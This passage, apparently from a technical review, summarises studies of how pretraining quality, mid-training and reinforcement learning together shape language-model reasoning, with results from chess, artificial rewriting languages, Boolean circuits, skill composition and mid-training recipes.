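- g(N, T) is the slope, or the gain in score each time RL computation increases tenfold.

When C_RL equals C_ref, the last bracket is zero and the expected score is f(L). If C_RL is a tenth of C_ref, the bracket is −1, so the expected score is lower by g.

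The first term has the form f(L) = a + b · exp(−cL), so the score rises as the loss falls. With the fitted values (a = 0.0314, b = 129.85 and c = 12.85), reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the expected score from about 14% to 24%. Across the runs, the rank correlation between loss and score after RL was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always had a higher score. More RL therefore brought the final ranking closer to the one set by pretraining, and did not let weakly pretrained models catch up.

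The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, has the form g(N, T) = d + e · log₁₀ T + h · log₁₀ N, where N is model size and T is the number of pretraining tokens. It rises with log₁₀ T (correlation 0.84). When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula leaving out one model size at a time, e stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, so a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gained about 1.6 to 1.9 points more from each tenfold increase in RL. Model size had a smaller effect, with h between 0.004 and 0.014.

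This seems to conflict with the arithmetic results, where RL added less once pretraining was thorough. The shape of a full learning curve can explain both findings. The formula is a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve, whose slope at score R is proportional to

(R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

where R₀ is the score before RL and A is the highest score that RL can reach. The slope is small near the start, largest in the middle and small again near the ceiling. The arithmetic models with the most thorough pretraining were close to their ceiling, while most chess models were still in the middle of the curve on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest chess puzzles, the best-pretrained models also had small slopes because they had little left to gain.

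The straight line must eventually fail, because it would predict scores above 100%. Only the runs of 20-million-parameter models were long enough to show signs of a ceiling. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% on the first four difficulty levels, and were generally higher for models with lower pretraining loss. For these small models, pretraining seems to affect both how fast RL improves scores and where they level off.

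The formula also predicts the results of runs it was not fitted to. For each of the 36 runs, Shen and colleagues fitted the formula to the other 35 and predicted the one left out. The typical error was about 1 point when they used the actual pretraining loss, and about 2 points when they predicted the loss from the model's size and token count. When they left out every run of a 680-million-parameter model, the typical error for those runs was nearly 5 points. Predictions for models larger than any in the fit are therefore much less certain.

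### Dividing computation between the two stages

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less computation for RL. Shen and colleagues started RL from earlier or later pretraining checkpoints and gave it the remaining computation. When the budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

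They also used the formula to search for the best division at model sizes and budgets they had not tried. The predicted share for RL rose from about 20%, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, to about 28%, where a 680-million-parameter model did. These percentages are approximate and less reliable than the upward trend, because a fairly wide range of divisions gave almost the same predicted score.

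The trend applies to pass@1. RL hardly changed pass@16 in the larger chess models, and spending the same computation on more pretraining often raised it more. The best way to divide computation between pretraining and RL therefore depends on whether a developer wants a model that is usually right on the first attempt or one that can solve more problems given several attempts. Comparing FLOPs also ignores running time, which can differ greatly for the same number of FLOPs because RL and pretraining use hardware differently.

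### Three changes in the choice of moves

Exact scoring also lets researchers see how RL changes individual decisions. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle position and calculated the average probability that the model gave to every legal move. They did this before RL and at several points during it, for a model with 50 million parameters. Three kinds of change were especially important:

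| Change | Correct move before RL | After RL | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move | Among the model's top three | Still in the top three, with higher probability | Easy puzzles |
| Finding an unlikely correct move | Outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | In the top three | Harder puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | Outside the top three | Still outside, while the model's original favourite gains probability | Harder puzzles |

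One puzzle at the hardest level shows the last two effects together. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the correct move unlikely. During RL, the correct move became the most probable, although a different wrong move kept a considerable share.

These changes are evidence against the idea that RL only sharpens the starting model's move probabilities. Pure sharpening would raise every probability to the same power α and rescale the results to sum to one. With α = 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. An unlikely move can therefore never overtake a likelier one. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting single value of α was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model's move probabilities before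 and after RL.

RL strengthened wrong moves even though they earn no reward. This was measured on test puzzles, where RL had neither rewarded nor penalised any move, so the changes must have carried over from the training puzzles, 70% of which came from the two easiest levels. Habits that work in easy puzzles, such as giving check whenever possible, could mislead the model in hard ones, though Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* uses a toy example to show a different mechanism, in which RL reinforces a common, mediocre action and neglects a better one that it rarely samples. That mechanism requires the mediocre action to earn some reward, which a wrong move in these puzzles never does.

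In their reasoning traces, the chess models considered a wider range of moves and proposed better ones as RL progressed, but they did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few traces from the 50-million-parameter model contained the correct line to a depth of four half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). RL improved the choice between short lines more than it improved long calculations, whereas in the arithmetic experiment it let models solve longer problems. This may be because each extra move in chess adds many alternatives, while the arithmetic problems state most of the relationships the model needs.

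### A check in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the chess study with language. They pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters, with the OLMo 2 architecture, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL also grew almost linearly with log₁₀ T.

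This makes it less likely that the chess pattern is specific to chess, but it tests only part of the formula. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't check the effect of N. All the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of the number of tokens.

The chess formula predicts the returns to RL within one domain but not transfer to other domains. The loss is measured on chess games, the RL uses chess puzzles, and the scores come from more chess puzzles. The mathematics check also used mathematics for both training and testing. The formula has no term for how similar the RL problems are to a new task, so a developer can't use it to predict whether RL on mathematics will help with law or programming.

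Even within one domain, the average loss may not show whether a model has learned a skill well enough for RL to extend it. In the arithmetic experiment, increasing the share of school problems from 0.1% to 1% determined whether RL on them worked, but it would have changed the average loss over the whole corpus very little. A developer would have to measure the loss on school problems separately to predict that result.

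## How new procedures are built from pretrained parts

In the chess experiment, RL sometimes made a very unlikely move the model's most likely one. But many problems need a multi-step procedure that the starting model almost never generates. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied how RL can produce such procedures. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what its training data contained and could check every step it generated.

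### A language of rewriting rules

The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one, two or three strings of two to six letters. No string is an expansion of more than one letter. A contraction reverses an expansion. For example, if c expands into ae, then the word bae contracts to bc.

Suppose that a also expands into bc. Two contractions then reduce bae to a single letter:

bae → bc → a

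A macro merges the two steps and rewrites `bae` directly as `a`. A parallel contraction also saves a step, by making two unrelated contractions at once. If `b` expands into `dff`, it turns `dffae` into `bc` by replacing `dff` with `b` and `ae` with `c`.

The pretraining data was chains of 5 to 50 random expansions and contractions, one per line, with no goal and no macros or parallel contractions. Each RL problem was a long word made by repeatedly expanding one letter. The model had to work back to that letter and earned a reward of 1 if it finished there.

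Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. A solution that makes one contraction at a time fits within this limit at the first of five difficulty levels, but is one step too long at the second, two steps too long at the third, and so on. RL used only the first three levels.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The length limit explains part of this gap, because with a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved some hard problems one contraction at a time. RL taught the model a shorter way to solve them, which it had almost never produced before.

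### From single steps to macros

Early in RL, correct answers consisted mostly of single contractions, and the model became more reliable at making them. Macros became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions by about 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later, and their use grew steadily.

The discovery of new macros peaked at around 10,000 iterations. By the end, most macros in the model's answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model had therefore built up a stock of reusable steps and no longer depended on a new lucky shortcut for each problem.

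This order makes sense given how RL works. The model presumably produced the first macros by accident, when it left out a line and still wrote the right result. Such an accident earns a reward only if the rest of the answer is correct, so it helps if the model can already do single steps reliably, as in the earlier ten-step example.

### How comparison removes invalid shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same problems and four answers per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

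Rejection fine-tuning failed even though it explored plenty of new rewrites. Most of them broke the rules of the language. An answer could contain an invalid rewrite and still earn the full reward, because the program checked only the format, the final letter and whether each line started from the word that ended the previous one.

GRPO also learns from the wrong answers. Suppose it samples G answers to a problem and n of them are correct. If a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones, the advantages of all the answers that contain it add up to

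√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The sum is positive when the rewrite is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, and negative when it is less common. In the earlier example, the two correct answers each had an advantage of about +1.73, and the six wrong ones each had about −0.58. An invalid shortcut that appears in one correct answer and four wrong ones has a sum of 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58, so GRPO makes it rarer. A valid macro that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a sum of about +2.89.

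Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two correct answers, one of which contains the shortcut, so it trains the model to copy the shortcut along with the rest of that answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that the two methods would change the model in the same direction if samples were unlimited and updates were very small. They attribute the difference to repeatedly imitating small batches of successes.

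The formula leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so it gives only the direction of the effect. GRPO would also strengthen an invalid shortcut that usually leads to the right final answer, just as it strengthens a valid macro.

### Why contractions had to come in chains

Whether RL produced macros depended on how contractions were arranged in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight, ρ, and a higher ρ makes a contraction more likely when the current word allows one. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of choosing the contraction is 1 in 4 when ρ is 1 and 4 in 7 when ρ is 4.

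Raising ρ has two effects. The data contains more contractions in total, and more of them follow directly after another contraction. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer in a row:

| Pretraining data | Contractions overall | Contractions in a row | Macros and parallel steps during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | Fewer | Fewer | Did not develop reliably |
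| Control | About the same as ρ = 2 | Fewer than ρ = 2 | Similar to ρ = 1 |
| ρ = 2 | More than ρ = 1 | More than ρ = 1 | Developed |
| Higher ρ | More still | More still | Developed earlier and more strongly |

The control model practised contractions about as often as the ρ = 2 model and then went through the same RL, but it didn't develop macros in the same way. To do so, it needed examples in which one contraction led to another, not just the same amount of practice.

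In the earlier arithmetic result, a 1% share of simple school problems was enough for RL to extend a skill to a new setting. Here, two datasets with nearly equal shares of the relevant operation led to different results because they arranged it differently. If the same is true of ordinary text, a complete worked derivation would prepare a model for RL better than the same steps scattered across unrelated documents.

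Chains may matter for two reasons. A macro replaces consecutive contractions, so a model that often writes them one after another has more sequences to compress. Practice with chains may also make the model better at reducing words before RL starts, which would give it more rewards to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Boolean circuits in a released model

In the artificial language, a macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model could memorise the ones that earn rewards. To test whether a model can learn something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times larger, to simplify Boolean circuits. These circuits combine true and false values through gates. The gate ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

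B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ false is A, so a model can simplify A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A by removing one gate at a time, or by using a macro that does it in a single step. The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach Qwen what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time. The SFT examples included none of the macros that the researchers later analysed.

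As before, a length limit meant that the harder problems could not be solved one step at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with 16 attempts, and each of these solutions used at least one valid macro. A program checked every step, and no correct final answer depended on an invalid step.

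The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't rely on memorised strings. Four kinds of macro show how far its skill extended:

| Macro | Needed during RL? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third macro is good evidence of transfer, although nine circuits is a small test. Like the first two, it finds a part of the circuit whose value never changes and removes it. The fourth, known as absorption, works differently because X ∧ Y can be true or false and neither gate simplifies on its own. The model therefore can't build it by merging two steps of the kind it used in the other three.

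Qwen's pretraining data very probably included Boolean algebra, which makes it harder to tell how much of the successful transfer came from RL. But the model never used absorption, a standard textbook rule, so general knowledge of the subject was not enough to make it use the rule.

### Combining skills takes practice

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked a related question, whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. They gave 25 operations on strings meaningless names such as "func_16". One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses the string. Removing the repeated letter from "tiheass" gives "tiheas", and reversing that gives "saehit".

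Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned individual operations through fine-tuning, then trained with RL on problems that gave only the operations' names. One RL run used single operations and another used pairs, with different operations held out for testing. The model trained on single operations reached about 90% accuracy on them, but stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three operations, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three by less than one percentage point.

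RL also changed the types of error the model made. Before RL, more than half of its failures on problems combining three operations came from ignoring the combination, for instance by applying only one function. After RL on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most remaining errors came from applying a single operation incorrectly. On problems combining five operations, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks.

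This makes a strong case that RL can teach a model to combine skills, but it doesn't show that the ability was new. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that a large pretrained model may already have learned patterns for combining skills. Llama's pretraining text probably contained a lot of code in which one function calls another.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, but only in a model that had already learned basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning. RL on combinations of string operations, without any RL on Countdown, raised the share of three-number puzzles this model solved from about 17% to 35%. The same string training failed completely in a model without those basic skills.

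Other studies also found that practising skills separately is a poor substitute for practising how to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but usually failed problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with lists, trees and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask Qwen3-4B-Instruct to insert one number into a list, while a combined problem asked for a series of insertions and deletions. RL on combined problems helped with both kinds, while RL on single-step problems barely helped with combined ones. The same was true of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The runs lasted only 30 training steps, so longer training might have reduced the difference, although Yuan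 and colleagues' model still couldn't combine operations after hundreds of training steps on single ones.

A bound from He and colleagues helps explain this. Under their assumptions, the chance of failing a combined problem is at most C · ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps and C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise partway through a longer solution. For a 20-step solution, C is at least 20, so with a 1% error rate the bound can at best guarantee a failure rate of no more than 20%. If some of those situations are five times rarer in training than in real solutions, C rises to 100 and the bound reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. Conversely, a model that solves combined problems must usually get the first step right, so it also gets practice at single steps.

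The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees and found that models learned balanced forms, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones. After RL, the models could use tree shapes that had not appeared in training, but they still struggled when most of the operations were on the right-hand side.

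In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) conclude that a few SFT examples with no available shortcut teach models to combine operations, and that RL preserves this ability without extending it to deeper combinations. They studied program writing with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Their conclusion about RL conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result on three and four operations. The disagreement may arise because writing a program and predicting a program's output are different tasks, but nobody has yet tested both under the same conditions.

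### Sudden learning and outright failure

Combining skills doesn't help if no attempt earns a reward. In the Manufactoria experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct earned no reward at first on one family of puzzles, but eventually solved every puzzle in it. In these puzzles, the model writes a small program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

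Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. Progress soon levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing all the tests. They then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

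Simple arithmetic helps explain the jump. Each step used 48 puzzles, with 16 programs for each. If 0.1% of programs succeed, on average fewer than one puzzle per step has a success to learn from. At 1%, about seven do, so each improvement makes the next one come faster.

Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution. On the original family, practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, depending on which skill the puzzles taught. Practice at matching colour patterns led to success, but practice at reading colours as binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult.

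In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues used RL to train the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised six features separately, such as gravity and moving containers. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined these features in new ways, compared with almost none before RL. This seems to conflict with the poor results from separate practice in *OMEGA* and in He and colleagues' study. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can join two existing pieces without a new line of reasoning.

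### Recombining operations and acquiring new ones

The same bouncing-ball model scored close to zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. He and colleagues found a similar limit in models tested on tasks that needed an extra skill. Practice at building search trees from single numbers helped only slightly with trees of two-dimensional points, which also require the model to split the points along one dimension. Training directly on the two-dimensional task worked much better.

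Transfer was also weak when only the presentation changed. He and colleagues turned the search-tree task into a story about patients booking appointments, and a graph task into one about spaceships travelling between planets. The underlying operations were the same, but the model had to recognise them in ordinary language, and its scores improved only modestly. Practice on the formal version of a problem evidently does little to teach a model to translate a story into that form.

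A model may also lack a whole method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with renamed numbers. Half the problems required finding the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. The other half gave the result and required finding the starting number, which suits working backwards. After RL on longer problems, models whose SFT examples used only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), and neither discovered the other method. A model with examples of both reached at least 95%, because RL taught it which method to use for each type of problem.

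These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, whereas macros in the artificial language took about 5,000 iterations to begin spreading, so the missing method might have appeared eventually. But each macro was a shorter way of writing contractions that the model could already perform, so even an accidental one was likely to fit into an otherwise correct answer. Longer training can't give a missing operation this advantage. The model has to produce the operation by chance and use it correctly before RL can reward it, unless worked examples teach it first or the reward gives credit for partial progress.

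## Preparing a model between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Priming used a thousand worked examples to prepare Llama for one puzzle. Mid-training applies the same idea to a whole subject, using datasets that range from thousands of examples to hundreds of billions of tokens.

*OctoThinker*, published in June 2025, first compared how Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B responded to RL on the same mathematics problems with the same GRPO settings. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama typically gave a final answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Llama's scores improved only slightly on most benchmarks and fell on GSM8K.

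### A mid-training recipe for Llama

To find out what Llama lacked, the researchers mid-trained it on different mixtures, usually for 20 billion tokens, and repeated the RL each time. The quality of the mathematical web pages mattered most. Two collections, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, raised Llama's scores by similar amounts before RL. RL then improved the MegaMath model a lot, while the FineMath model gained little and fell into the same repetition as the original Llama.

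The amount of mid-training text also had an effect that appeared only after RL. Checkpoints with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. Models with similar benchmark scores before RL can therefore differ greatly in how well they respond to it.

Worked solutions helped less predictably. Short solutions, at a tenth of the data, improved results after RL only once the researchers added general instructions and replies as another 1%. Long solutions, which can include reflection and backtracking, helped more but made RL unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in score. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept training stable for 400 steps.

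The final recipe has two stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Learning rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 200 billion | Constant | 72.5% mathematical web pages, 12.5% code or text containing code, 10% general web text, 5% questions and answers |
| Decay | 20 billion | Falls to a tenth | 55% mathematical web pages, 30% worked solutions, 10% instructions, 5% general web text |

The second stage produced three versions of each model, trained on long solutions, short solutions or both. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the MATH-500 score rose from 7.4% to 22.4% in the first stage, then to 25.8% with long solutions, 30.8% with both and 31.4% with short ones. After RL, however, the long-solution version led, finishing roughly level with Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind, mainly on hard problems.

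Matching Qwen on mathematics took about 220 billion tokens, compared with 8.3 million on Countdown. Some of the gain may come from imitation, because the long solutions included reasoning distilled from DeepSeek models. The researchers also chose worked solutions for their resemblance to the benchmarks. The recipe clearly makes Llama respond to RL on mathematics, but its effect on other subjects is unknown because all the tests after RL were in mathematics.

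### Mid-training and RL on the same budget

The mid-trained Llama also received far more computation than the Llama that went straight to RL. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this difference in an experiment with their small arithmetic models, which were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They gave every model the same total computation and varied how much of it went to RL.

Their accounting starts from the usual estimate that training a model with P parameters on one token takes 6P FLOPs. In RL, each token takes about 10P: 2P to generate it, 2P to run the reference model and 6P to update the model. One RL token therefore costs as much as 5/3 mid-training tokens. With six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, including the prompt, each RL problem costs as much as

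5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480 mid-training tokens

A budget of 1.05 billion tokens therefore covers 51,200 RL problems, or 50 steps. The formula counts every answer as the maximum length, even short ones, so it probably somewhat overstates the compute RL uses.

Both stages used the same mixture, with 80% of the budget on problems at the model's edge of competence (11 to 14 operations) and 20% on easier ones to prevent forgetting. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

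The best division depended on the goal:

| Goal | Best share of the budget for RL |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 on 11 to 14 operations | 20% |
| Pass@1 on 15 to 20 operations | 80% |
| Pass@128 on 15 to 20 operations, 4.2 billion tokens | 80% |
| Pass@128 on 15 to 20 operations, 8.4 billion tokens or more | 100% |

The last row shows that, given enough computation, RL alone reached the widest coverage of the hardest problems, so mid-training mainly saved time toward that goal. But 8.4 billion tokens is nearly as much as the 10 billion used to pretrain these models, and few developers could devote that proportion of their computation to RL. For pass@1, some mid-training remained worthwhile at every budget.

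The main comparison also contains an inconsistency. The text lists 100 steps for the RL-only run on a budget of 1 billion tokens, but the formula allows only 50. If the run lasted 100 steps, RL alone performed worse despite using twice its share of computation.

### Many solutions to the same problem

A developer can also prepare a model without any text from a stronger one. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write its own examples. They took problem-solving heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler parts. For each GSM8K training question and each heuristic, the model wrote 128 solutions. A program discarded those with wrong answers, and a reward model picked the one that best followed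 the heuristic. This gave 7,112 questions with up to 64 solutions each. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and trained it with RL using GRPO.

The table gives average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks. STaR is an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions without asking for different approaches.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
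| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 approaches per question | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 approaches per question | 48.2% | 47.6% |

RL reduced coverage when the model had no preparation, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but not when the model was prepared with 16 approaches. The improvement was only about four points, but it came entirely from text the model could already write.

RRV and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose the next token determines which approach a solution will take. If one token has probability 1 − ε, rewarding it changes its probability by about ηAε², where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. If N tokens are equally likely, rewarding one changes its probability by about ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N). The change is 0.0001ηA in the first case when ε = 0.01, and 0.25ηA in the second when N = 2. Reinforcement learning therefore hardly changes a model that almost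 always takes one approach, but it can still shift a model between several likely approaches. When an attempt fails, most of the probability its approach loses goes to the other likely approaches.

Two controls support the idea that variety matters. With the total number of examples held equal, 16 solutions to each of 463 questions gave results about 7% better after RL, in relative terms, than one solution to each of 7,408 questions. Solutions from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model, were less varied and led to lower pass@64.

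Models prepared with varied but incorrect solutions did worse after RL on all six benchmarks than models that had no preparation. Incorrect solutions did prepare Llama for Countdown, perhaps because a failed search can still be a good example of searching, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem may only demonstrate bad reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning as preparation

Self-generated solutions can't cover problems that the model never solves. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the model partial credit on such problems. They collected hard mathematics problems with reference solutions and kept those that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The model attempted each problem without seeing the reference solution. A second copy, which could see it, then judged how much of the solution's approach the attempt contained.

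The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1, so a score of 3 earns 0.5. One version of ExpRL rewards the whole answer. The other scores the answer after each section and gives each section after the first the change in score it produced. After 230 steps of this preparation, the model goes through ordinary RL. The table shows pass@1 after that second stage, except in the top row:

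| Preparation | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 26.6% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| GRPO with a 0/1 reward | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| ExpRL, whole answer | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| ExpRL, by section | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

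The accuracy of the reward clearly depends on the hidden references. On mathematics, the judge's average error rate was 17.8% with the right reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a reference for a different problem, which is no better than guessing. The evidence for wider coverage is weaker, because rewarding whole answers had raised pass@16 on the 2026 AIME only from 80.3% to 81.0% before the second stage.

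Partial credit also lost its advantage when a program could test answers well. When Xiang and colleagues prepared Qwen3-8B on a mix of mathematics, science and code, ExpRL beat ordinary GRPO on average in mathematics and science. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, ExpRL raised the score from 36.5% to 41.9%, but GRPO reached 55.0%. Correct programs can differ greatly from the reference solution, and running them gives a better training signal than comparing them with it.

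Ordinary documents can also supply the material for RL. In the second part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) describe a form of mid-training in which a model learns to think while it reads. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts short passages of reasoning into web pages and mathematical text, and a smaller model learns to predict the expanded text. During RL, the smaller model reads the start of a passage, writes its own thoughts and continues the text. It earns a reward of 1 if gpt-oss-120b judges that the continuation matches the original well enough, and 0 otherwise.

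They tested this on Llama-3-8B, with ordinary RL on mathematics as the final stage. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Mid-training | Tokens | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 10.5 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2% | 34.8% |
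| Text with inserted thoughts, then RL | 11 billion | 33.9% | 38.4% |

A shorter run with RL reached 37.9% after 8.7 billion tokens, so the extra tokens don't explain the last row. But the final stage added only 4.5 points to the model that had already been through RL, compared with 12.6 points to the one that had only imitated inserted thoughts, because much of the benefit of RL had come earlier. Llama also learned from thoughts written by a far larger model, so the comparison with ordinary text can't separate that help from the benefit of learning to think during mid-training.

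### Why Qwen responds differently

The same preparation harmed Qwen at first. Tan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0% across five benchmarks before any mid-training. The average fell to 47.4% after training on ordinary text and to 42.9% after training on text with inserted thoughts. A thousand steps of RL then brought the model trained on inserted thoughts back to 59.5%. For Qwen, RL during mid-training therefore did little more than reverse the losses from the imitation stage, although GPQA-Diamond rose from 38.8% to 42.5%. These scores were measured before any final RL, so they don't show whether the preparation would have helped later.

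Imitation also damaged Qwen in the ExpRL experiments, where SFT on the reference solutions cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's pass@1 on the 2026 AIME from about 51% to 6%. Later RL recovered only part of the loss. A likely reason is that the Qwen3 models already had good reasoning habits, which imitating a different style disrupted. Llama-3-8B, which Tan and colleagues chose as their main model because it had not been through mid-training, had few such habits to disrupt. A recipe that helps a weak starting model can evidently make a strong one worse.

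### Tasks outside the preparation data

Preparing Llama on self-generated maths solutions showed no sign of harming its performance in other subjects. RRV and colleagues used only GSM8K questions for this preparation, but after RL the prepared models also did better on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. On its task of assigning people to teams, the original model scored 25.7%, the model with RL alone 23.5%, and the model prepared with 32 approaches per question before RL 39.1%. On the murder mysteries, the corresponding scores were 50.5%, 53.2% and 56.9%. Scores on object placement hardly changed.

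Results are less encouraging for agents, which act over many turns instead of writing one answer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one environment and tested it in others. The environments included WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text; and SciWorld, a text-based laboratory.

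They used two starting models. The first had only a short period of RL on WebShop, which raised its success there to 34.4%. It almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after extensive RL. The second therefore had a warm-up, which consisted of SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. The warm-up included nothing from Sokoban. The table shows success rates before and after RL:

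| RL environment | Test environment | In the warm-up? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 30.5% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
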